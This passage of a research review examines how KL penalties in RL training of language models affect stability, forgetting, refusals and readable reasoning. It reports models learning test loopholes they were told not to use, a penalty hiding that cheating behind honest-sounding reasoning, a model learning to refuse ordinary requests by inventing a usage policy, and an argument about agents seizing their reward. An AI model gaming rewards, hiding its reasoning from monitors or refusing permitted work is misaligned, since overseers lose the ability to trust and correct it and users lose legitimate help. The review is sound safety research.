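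Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty had been limiting whichever part of the reward had the strongest influence on training. Without the penalty, the model trained for correctness became more accurate and wordier, while the self-aligned model became less accurate and terser. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a smaller β magnifies every difference in reward, whether or not the reward measures accuracy. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the differences between the results with and without the penalty are small.

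*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe for training models to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. In the June version, RL with no KL penalty (β = 0) raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 41.9% to 57.2% on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark. The team had also tried a small penalty, which made training collapses less severe but gave lower reward overall. They don't give the β, the rewards or the number of runs for that test. Any KL penalty would be expected to lower training reward somewhat, and it is unclear whether test scores fell too.

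The way the team chose its final model also favoured β = 0. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, but the team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. A collapse at step 400 didn't matter if the model was already good at step 300, so a penalty that softened collapse would do little to improve the final model. A team that planned to train for thousands of steps might have chosen a different β. Ivison and colleagues expect that longer runs would give much better results.

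The team also tested another anchor, SFT before RL. Fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 9B on example solutions lowered its score from 41.9% to 35.5%, and a larger set of examples lowered it to 31.3%. The same two sets raised the older Qwen 3 8B from 7.3% to 11.5% and 16.4%, so the team used SFT only for the older model. These differences are larger than any measured for the KL penalty, but they are probably due more to the examples than to anchoring. Other models had written the examples, and Qwen 3.5 had less to learn from them because it had already been trained extensively.

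The largest reported gain from removing the KL penalty comes from Hong, Guo and colleagues' *APO* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images as well as text, on 20,000 problems. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the original model scored 57.8. RL raised that to 60.5 with the penalty and 64.1 without it. On MathVerse, a similar test, the trained model scored 37.5 with the penalty and 38.9 without it. The paper doesn't state β or the number of seeds.

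Without the penalty, MathVista accuracy rose faster at first but then declined, while the penalised run kept improving. The unpenalised model also did worse on two broader tests of image understanding, which Hong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. They appear to report each run's peak score, so the 3.6-point gap on MathVista leaves out the later decline.

### Runs that stall without a brake

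GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so the model has to keep producing varied answers. If it gets a question right half the time, a group of 16 answers will almost always include both successes and failures. But if its answers become so uniform that it is right 99% of the time on some questions and 1% of the time on others, about 85% of groups will provide no signal. Losing the signal is harmless on questions the model has mastered, but entropy collapse also removes it on questions the model still gets wrong.

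*ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to turn questions into database queries. With the penalty weight β at zero, entropy, a measure of variety in the model's outputs, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off. A second run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had stalled. This supports using a penalty early in training, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty at step 80 helped, because the first run never had one.

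Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller penalty in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, where they trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms. They report that training collapsed easily at β = 0 and that β = 0.0001 prevented this. Their evidence is a plot of the format reward, which checks whether the model laid out its answer as instructed. But their best recipe, which raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 23.3 to 35.4, had no format reward, so the plotted runs used a different setup. They give no final score for a run at β = 0.

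Removing the anchor does not always cause collapse. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that β = 0 still worked well on grade-school mathematics, and that β = 0.1 did more harm. The paper's method gives the model part of a correct solution and gradually moves the starting point back, so the model has less to discover for itself. The paper suggests this may be why it didn't collapse.

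A developer can also prevent collapse by other means. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on prolonged training, compared four settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

- no KL penalty and no other protection
- a KL penalty with β = 0.0001
- the looser upper clipping limit from DAPO
- a bonus for variety that switches on when entropy falls below a target

The last three all reduced the collapse, and NVIDIA adopted the penalty and the looser clipping together. Neither the clipping limit nor the variety bonus refers to the starting model, so a developer who only wants to keep a run learning can replace the KL penalty with a method that doesn't anchor the model. Ivison and colleagues did much the same for TMax, stabilising training with larger groups, higher numerical precision and a token mask similar to GLM-5's.

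The standard KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses models that may decline to answer and lose reward for mistakes. Suppose the reference model answers 90% of the time and loses an average of 0.2 reward per answer because many are wrong. Its expected loss is 0.18. A model that declines everything loses nothing, but its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10, or about 2.3. Declining everything therefore scores better than matching the reference whenever the penalty coefficient β is below 0.18/2.3, or about 0.08. The paper finds that for realistic settings this threshold is above the usual range of β, which it gives as 0.001 to 0.05.

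The direction of the divergence matters a lot. With β = 0.01, the optimum under the standard penalty in this example has the model answering about two prompts in a hundred million. Under the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), it answers about 4.5% of the time, so roughly half of all groups of 16 would still contain an attempt to learn from. GRPO's usual penalty in effect uses the reversed divergence, so it is fairly good at keeping a behaviour from disappearing. This may partly explain why such small values of β have a visible effect in GRPO experiments.

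### Why a fixed reference gets in the way

*Scaling Up RL* also reports the opposite problem. As training continued, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so the policy changed less and less. This could happen even at β = 0.0001, probably because of the k3 formula. If a sampled token is 10,000 times less likely than under the reference policy, k3 is about 9,990. Multiplied by β, that is about 1, as large as a typical adjusted score in GRPO. An ordinary logarithm would have given 9.2, and a penalty of less than 0.001.

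Tokens with very large weights are rare, but each batch in NVIDIA's run contained 4,096 answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, so some would turn up. NVIDIA also sampled at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. As the model moves further from a fixed reference, more tokens carry very large weights.

NVIDIA's solution was to reset the reference model when scores fell or stopped improving. At each reset, the team also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates. They started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, and trained it in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total.

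The first run gives the best evidence that resetting helped. Scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the team extended that run without a reset, but kept improving when they replaced the reference, cleared the optimiser and continued with the same settings. The team made both changes at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Those gains came from the whole recipe, which also included more varied tasks, looser clipping, more answers per question and eventually a longer context. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often ignored. NVIDIA isolated the penalty only to measure its effect on entropy, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to these gains.

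NVIDIA justifies keeping a penalty that needs regular resets by arguing that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models, which have to change a lot before they can reason at all. Its own starting model could already write coherent chains of thought. This is plausible, but Skywork-OR1 and TMax are counterexamples, since both started from models with substantial post-training and used no penalty. However, the β that Skywork tried and rejected was ten times NVIDIA's.

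The reference policy also takes up memory and computing time. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of a 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes, and one of a trillion-parameter model needs 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The copy has to process every answer used in training.

Dropping the reference policy probably saves only a modest amount of time, though. In Han and colleagues' runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, 69% of the GPU time went to generating answers, which doesn't involve the reference policy. Their self-aligned reward needs one extra pass over each answer, much as a reference policy does. Over 200 steps, the update phase took 15.20 GPU-hours with that reward and 15.13 without it, although the answers were also somewhat shorter with the reward.

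### Changing the penalty instead of removing it

If the penalty slows learning in some places and protects it in others, a developer can vary it. Hong and colleagues relaxed it for correct answers to hard questions. For each group of eight answers, they calculated d, the share that were wrong, and gave each correct answer a penalty weight of

β · (1 − e^(e·(d − 1)))

where e is about 2.718. Wrong answers kept the full β. If one answer in eight was wrong, each correct answer carried 91% of the usual penalty. If half were wrong, it carried 74%, and if seven were wrong, the single correct answer carried 29%. The reasoning is that a rare success may be something the reference policy could hardly ever do, so that is where staying close to it costs most.

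This version scored 66.1 on MathVista, against 60.5 with a constant penalty and 64.1 with none. The result depended on the shape of the curve. A straight line, 1 − d, scored 63.5, slightly worse than no penalty, and a cubic curve scored 64.6.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty at each token by the model's certainty at that token, raised to a power. With a power of 500, a token with certainty 0.9999 keeps 95% of its penalty, while one with certainty 0.99 keeps less than 1%. The model can then explore where it was unsure and stays anchored elsewhere. On a small task with numbers one digit longer than in earlier training, powers from 10 to 500 slightly beat the standard penalty, averaged over nine seeds, but the error margins were wide. A power of 10,000 weakens the penalty even where the model is almost certain, and performance dropped drastically.

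Projects agree less about how the penalty should change over time. *ReToolSQL* lowers it to zero, but Hong and colleagues describe two projects that do the reverse. OThink-MR1 raises the penalty gradually, and MM-Eureka adds one only in its second stage. These choices probably address different failures. The database model lost its variety within 40 steps, so it needed protection early. Hong and colleagues' own unpenalised model learned well at first and then declined, which would favour adding the penalty later.

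### Gains compared with noise

A gain of half a point is hard to detect on the benchmarks that developers usually quote. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that scores on small mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. AIME 2024, a popular competition test, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model with even odds of answering each question correctly, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 9 points. With that much noise, each model would need roughly 1,800 runs of the test for a true gain of 0.6 points to be two standard errors above zero.

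Han and colleagues tested on 13,736 questions, which greatly reduces this noise. Treating each question as an independent trial gives a standard error of about 0.57 points for the difference between two of their averages. Their 0.6-point gain is about one standard error, and their 0.8-point loss is about one and a half. The true error from the choice of questions is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions. But the calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Han and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used.

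Hong and colleagues' 3.6-point gain looks firmer, but if they used MathVista's standard subset of 1,000 questions, it is still only about 1.7 standard errors. Comparing peak scores also favors their run without a penalty, which was the less stable one, because a score that swings widely will reach a higher maximum by luck. Together, the two sets of scores are compatible with either no true gain from removing the penalty or a gain of a point or two.

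The collapses are easier to believe than the gains, because a three-quarters drop in entropy within 40 steps is much too large to be evaluation noise. The published curves don't show how often runs collapse, since estimating that takes many seeds and one run shows only that collapse is possible.

### From small models to frontier runs

The mechanisms in these experiments probably carry over to frontier runs better than the measured effect sizes do. A large model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from groups with identical scores and moves away from a fixed reference as training continues. But the size of each effect depends on how long training lasts, and most of these runs were short. Han and colleagues trained for 500 steps, as did Ivison and colleagues in most of their runs. R1-Zero, now an old model, was trained for 10,400 steps.

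Longer training could raise or lower the gain from removing the penalty. A fixed penalty has more time to become an obstacle, as NVIDIA found, so removing it could add much more than 0.6 points. But forgetting and instability also have more time to build up, as they did in Hong and colleagues' experiment. A lab that trains one model for mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation would also count losses outside mathematics, which a narrow benchmark doesn't measure.

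Large developers may also have less need for the penalty to keep training stable. Ivison and colleagues attribute their collapses partly to numerical mismatches between generation and training, and partly to tasks that took many steps. A well-funded lab can spend more on fixing the mismatches and can use other stabilisers for the long tasks. No published pair of runs at the scale of GLM-5 or MAI-Thinking-1 seems to differ only in β.

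Zhipu said it dropped the penalty from GLM-5 to speed up training. In Hong and colleagues' curves, the unpenalised model led early and then declined, which supports a gain in speed more strongly than a higher final score. A penalised run might reach the same accuracy later, in which case removing the penalty saves computing time without improving the finished model. The small studies mostly compare final or best scores, so it is hard to tell from them how much time would be saved.

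## What protection is lost when the anchor is loosened?

A KL penalty at the strengths developers have published gives little protection against reward hacking on its own. It may do more to stop a model from forgetting earlier training, though models trained with RL and no penalty already forget less than models trained with SFT. In one set of experiments, a penalty made hacking harder to spot because the models kept describing honest work while they cheated.

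Most of the evidence comes from universities, Meta, independent researchers and the UK government, who worked mainly with open-weight models much smaller than those at the frontier. The exception is a 2023 OpenAI study, which used the company's own models. None of the evidence shows what happens in a leading closed lab's current training runs.

### Why the penalty looks like a safety measure

Extreme strategies are rare in human writing, so a model that imitates human writing should rarely produce them, and a penalty on drift from that model should keep them rare. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior, the reward as evidence, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective as the posterior. An output with zero probability under the prior therefore has zero probability under the posterior,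 whatever its reward.

Most bad outputs are rare but not impossible for the starting model. A penalty that allows little divergence from that model protects against them, but one that allows a lot mostly doesn't. Suppose the starting model produces some output once in a million answers. A policy within 0.01 nats of it can produce that output at most about once in 600 answers. At 1 nat, the maximum rises to nearly 10% of answers, and at 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful writing, it is about 76%.

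Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, accept part of this case. They show that KL divergence is a better measure to limit than total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If a designer limits total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, which is bad if maximising the reward is dangerous. This holds even when the starting model imitates trusted people perfectly. But they argue that a KL limit can also fail badly when the starting model is only a learned imitation.

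### An imitator cannot rule out what it has never seen

The difficulty starts when a model imperfectly imitates the people its designer trusts. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it with probability 1 in 1,000. The imitator is nearly perfect by the usual training measure, the divergence of the people from the imitator, which is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never would.

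Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction. This is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. Trusted people choose the first actions in a long sequence. An agent then takes over and maximises a utility function, under a limit on its total divergence from the imitator. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal utility is dangerous, for example because the surest way to earn it is to seize control of the reward. The proof has four steps:

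1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture. Write a second program that copies it until some simple event occurs that has never occurred before, and then switches to a strategy with near-maximal utility.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra length covers a description of the utility function, a test for the event, a number that sets how good the strategy must be, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first program's.
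3. Until the event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on the near-optimal strategy. A policy that follows this strategy from then on is at most Δ bits away from the imitator, however long it runs.

More training data barely helps. It covers more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe, but the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. As a practical comparison, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still meet road conditions that no dataset contained.

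Δ might be about 700 nats, if code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions takes 1,000 bits. That is far more than the budget of 10 nats for one short piece of text, but the theorem applies to total divergence over the agent's whole life. A model that drifts by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 2,000 nats over 200,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than the average per token.

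They also ran an experiment on Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open-weight model. An RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, the original model wrote the student's, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive replies from the student on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed β, either the agent found a strategy whose reward made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. The team instead built in a hard limit on the agent's KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

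The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silent turns, the original model also assigns silence a high probability, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing transcripts, chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The evidence is thin, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had earned too little reward.

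This supports only part of the theory. It shows that RL can use a small budget to switch a model into a simple pattern that few real teachers would follow. It doesn't show that near-optimal strategies are simple in general, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that optimality is not what makes silence simple. Real language models are also not Solomonoff predictors. The theorem also leaves out a practical obstacle, which is that RL learns only from outputs it samples. It would never sample a strategy with a probability of 2^−1000 in one go, although it might get there through a series of likelier steps.

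Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a "pessimistic" imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, limiting divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the people themselves. The plausible models often disagree, so the imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation. They also acknowledge that any penalty of this kind could hold back a superhuman system.

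### Rewards with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a weakness that would remain even if the starting model were ideal. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's usefulness and X is the error in measuring it. The error is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare, meaning that for every positive a, the probability of an error above x exceeds e^(−ax) once x is large enough.

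The key step is a construction. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of outcomes above it to c/t. Each of those outcomes is worth more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average reward. The divergence this costs is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(t)]

where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, −log P(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, −log P(t) equals t, and the cost stays near c. Setting c to 10 shows the difference:

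| Original tail P(t) | Threshold t | Probability raised to | Gain in average reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−t (light) | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| e^−t (light) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed rows, the model behaves normally almost all the time but on rare occasions produces an output with an enormous, spurious reward. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high while its divergence from the starting model stays close to zero, and it is no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

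In the other direction, they prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Under those conditions, a developer should loosen the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues give several reasons why the catastrophe may not happen. Their theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but training might find better ones. They tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences that fooled the larger model and found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

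Bounded rewards prevent this failure, and most reasoning recipes use pass-or-fail rewards, which are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the starting model can improve its average reward by at most 0.1. The theorem is more relevant to agents with unbounded rewards. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would avoid the problem but also teach the agent to ignore huge losses.

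Bounded rewards can still be hacked. The theory's reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not. In a coding task, for example, when a program fools the tests, its whole score is error because it does no useful work.

### Penalties and reward hacking in practice

If the KL penalty prevented reward hacking, a stronger penalty should produce a better model by some measure that the model wasn't trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, at OpenAI, tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model to represent true human preferences and trained policies against a simpler proxy for it. As the policies moved away from the starting model, true reward rose and then fell. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable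 LLM Post-Training* (2026) and found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve true reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the true judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict its scores, then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to maximize the smaller judge's scores. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in different runs. Every run showed similar reward hacking, with scores from the true judge falling during training.

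This comparison covers a wider range of β than most recipes use, but it isn't conclusive. The team reports no seeds and used one policy and one judge, and the judge scored answers without reasoning first. GRPO's faulty form of the penalty is also weak against a hack that has become common. Even a correct penalty at β = 0.1 would have left room for hacks. By the optimum formula, an output that starts a million times rarer than an honest one overtakes it if its reward is about 1.4 higher, or roughly 1.4 standard deviations on GRPO's scale.

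The same team found a much stranger hack when it trained with judges that reason before scoring and no penalty. After about 1,100 steps, Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 scored these responses highly, the latter on a public benchmark where the model beat a Gemini baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing. A penalty should be best at suppressing outputs like these, which the starting model would rarely write. But Liu and colleagues varied β only with the weaker kind of judge, so their results don't show whether a penalty would have prevented this hack.

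Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give better evidence that a penalty does something useful. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates which of a reward model's judgements are too fragile to trust. For each answer in a group, it computes

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the answer's score relative to the group average, h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the group's average representation. Δ is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would change A's sign. This Δ is unrelated to the program length in Cohen and colleagues' proof. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.3 keeps two-thirds of its influence, while one with Δ = 0.05 gets a multiplier of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction.

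On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a penalty of β = 0.01, ordinary training raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 15.7% to 21.0%, and SignCert-PO raised it to 60.0%. These are averages over three seeds, with a larger reward model as the judge. Under ordinary training, true reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell, so the penalty did not prevent hacking. But when β was cut to 0.001, true reward collapsed with SignCert-PO as well.

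SignCert-PO therefore still needs a KL penalty, and Ono and colleagues describe the two as complementary. This is consistent with the results from Meta and Yale. In both studies, a penalty alone failed to stop hacking, but the second study suggests that a penalty can be necessary even when it isn't sufficient. Neither result transfers directly to mathematics and coding, where a program gives the reward. A program has no final layer to perturb, and its mistakes are usually loopholes that remain even when the policy stays close to its starting point.

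### A penalty can hide the hack

Developers often watch for hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. *Preliminary investigation* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that a KL penalty made reasoning less faithful.

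Researchers trained open-weight models on coding problems so hard that the models initially solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests had three known loopholes. The researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them, but based the reward only on passing the tests. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway, with or without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

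The penalty, with β at 0.02, made the models' reasoning less faithful. In the single run on Qwen-2.5-32B without a penalty, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful, compared with close to 100% with a penalty. Across three seeds on Olmo-3-32B, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than the exact numbers for Qwen.

UK AISI offers an explanation based on how the penalty works. The reference policy writes about solving problems honestly. To get full marks, a model has to depart from the reference in its code, but not in its reasoning if it can use a simple loophole without writing out how. Text about cheating then slightly increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so training removes the text and leaves the cheating in place. Consistent with this, the reasoning diverged much less from the reference in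 the unfaithful runs than in the faithful ones.

Two changes to the training support this account. When the team applied the penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning, unfaithfulness fell by about half. When it kept the penalty everywhere but deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning was unfaithful, the reasoning became almost entirely faithful, even though a successful hack earned 4. UK AISI is unsure whether the second change is wise, because a model might learn to satisfy the monitor rather than reason openly.

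Models whose reasoning openly described their hacking showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on other tests as models that hacked while their reasoning sounded honest. This may be because a model that reasons its way to cheating learns something more general than one that memorises a trick. So a penalty may limit how far a bad habit spreads while making it harder to detect.

The setup favoured unfaithful reasoning in some ways, because the same three loopholes worked on every problem and a model could memorise them. A harder exploit might force the model to reason about it openly. But when UK AISI asked newer commercial models to find exploits in several test environments without reasoning, they almost always could. The effect may also extend to on-policy distillation, used in the last stage of GLM-5's training, since that method also rewards each reasoning token for resembling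 another model's text.

### What drift does cost

The better case for an anchor is that it preserves things the reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO or SFT. The GRPO runs had pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty. They then tested dozens of the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

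At the same score on the new task, models trained by RL kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while those trained by SFT lost much of it, with the largest losses in mathematics.

This seems to happen because RL reweights what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Removing the failures leaves a policy that uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, which diverges from the starting model by 0.7 nats. No other policy that always succeeds is closer. If the SFT examples all use method B, the model that reaches the same perfect score diverges by 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and an idealised class of policies that excludes real networks, RL converges on the nearest perfect policy even without a penalty on divergence.

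Shenfeld and colleagues also found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting elsewhere, whichever training method was used. Their headline figure comes from a toy network that sorted images of digits into odd and even, where the fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. In the toy task they could construct the SFT examples that required the least divergence, and training on those caused even less forgetting than RL did.

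The best predictor was KL(π_ref‖π), the reversed divergence that GRPO's penalty in effect reduces. The standard direction predicted almost as well in the toy task (R² of 0.93), so the choice of direction probably matters little.

The results on the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that a penalty would prevent very little forgetting in a real reasoning run, because there was not much forgetting to prevent. But Hong and colleagues' unpenalised model did get worse at broader tests of image understanding, and commercial runs can be much longer than either experiment.

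### Whether refusals survive

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, usually before or alongside reasoning RL. Forgetting those refusals would be more serious than losing a few points on a general-knowledge test. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used RL to make five models safer, four from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Mistral, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. The mathematics had nothing to do with safety, but safety scores fell as the models drifted, and they fell less in larger models. By the time drift reached about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed as well.

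Most of that drift came from SFT, which moves a model further than RL does for the same gain. Safety also fell in the team's one experiment with RL on general instructions, but that experiment used a reward for helpfulness, which conflicts directly with refusing. Reasoning RL might not affect refusals, because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't directly conflict with them.

The evidence therefore supports two opposite predictions about outcome RL. One is that refusals should mostly survive it, because RL on pass-or-fail rewards keeps a model close to its starting point. The other is that refusals should weaken in a long enough run, because in many settings safety fell as models drifted further from theirs. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety-tuned models refused less often after training on mathematics, but that training was SFT. Neither team ran the direct test, which would count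 refusals after outcome RL on mathematics or code. The UK AISI experiment is a related cause for concern, because outcome RL taught models to do what they had been instructed not to do, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose to make safety training sturdier in advance, so that it needs less anchoring later. Instead of maximising the average reward, their method maximises the worst average reward that any policy within a given KL distance could have. That works out as

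−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

which punishes occasional failures heavily when λ is small. With λ = 0.2, a model that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. A model that earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise has a higher average, 0.9, but scores only 0.45. Models trained this way kept more of their refusals after later fine-tuning. The method also worked for mathematics. After further training on code, an ordinary model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 73.0% to 42.3%, while a model trained with the new objective fell only to 64.5%.

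### The penalty protects whatever the reference does

What a KL penalty protects depends on the reference policy. If the reference is a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, the penalty helps preserve those refusals. If it is a raw pretrained model, as in DAPO's setting, there are no trained refusals to preserve, and a penalty would work against any attempt to teach them. If a developer resets the reference after the model has learned to cheat, the penalty helps preserve the cheating. In UK AISI's experiment, the reference was honest, but the penalty preserved the wording of honest reasoning without preserving its connection to what the model did.

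The choice of prompts also matters, because training measures divergence only on the prompts it uses. A run on mathematics and code never compares the model's refusals with the reference model's, so it protects them only to the extent that limiting drift on those tasks also limits forgetting on others. A developer who wants to preserve refusals could include dangerous requests in the RL prompts or reward refusals directly. Either would probably do more than raising β on mathematics problems.

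How much protection a developer loses by removing a penalty depends heavily on the kind of penalty. Dropping one with a β of 0.001 and a reference model that is updated every few hundred steps sacrifices some stability and perhaps some resistance to forgetting, but almost no protection against reward hacks that score higher than legitimate solutions. More is lost when a developer drops a tight limit on how far a model can move from a safety-trained reference, because such a limit can keep behaviour rare if it is very rare in the reference. But few developers of reasoning models could have kept a limit that tight, since it would also have blocked much of the improvement they were training for.

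## Is readable reasoning being given up at the leading labs?

Leading models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, but most of this loss doesn't look deliberate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI researchers attributed this to the model's greater intelligence. Critics pointed to a design choice that lets the model do more computation without writing it out, and some called that choice a concession to competition. OpenAI's later research gives some support to each side.

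Most of the evidence comes from closed labs and from UK AISI, which tests their models before release. The labs publish scores for finished models but much less about how they were trained, so it is easier to show that readability fell than to show why.

### Why a model's reasoning is readable at all

A model reasons in readable language because it learned to write by imitating people. After pretraining and SFT, almost everything it is likely to write is ordinary prose, mathematics or code. Its first successes in RL are therefore readable too, and training makes similar outputs more likely. The model also has to write down intermediate results on long problems and read them back, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token.

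Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that readable reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, but warned that this chance may be fragile. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning and actions.

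Outcome RL does not reward readability, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning is a clear argument or private abbreviations. If the abbreviations work slightly better, RL favours them. Suppose the reference policy reasons in plain English 1,000 times as often as in some shorthand, and that English leads to the right answer 80% of the time and shorthand 85%. If those success rates stay fixed, the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the relative frequency of shorthand by exp(0.05/β). At β = 0.01 the factor is 148, and shorthand stays about seven times rarer than English. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.007. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, the factor is e⁵⁰, and English all but disappears.

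Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that outcome RL, unlike SFT, permits a model's language to drift without limit. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model learned reasoning tasks that required behaviour the base model could not already produce. Training that only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do puts less pressure on it to develop a new way of writing.

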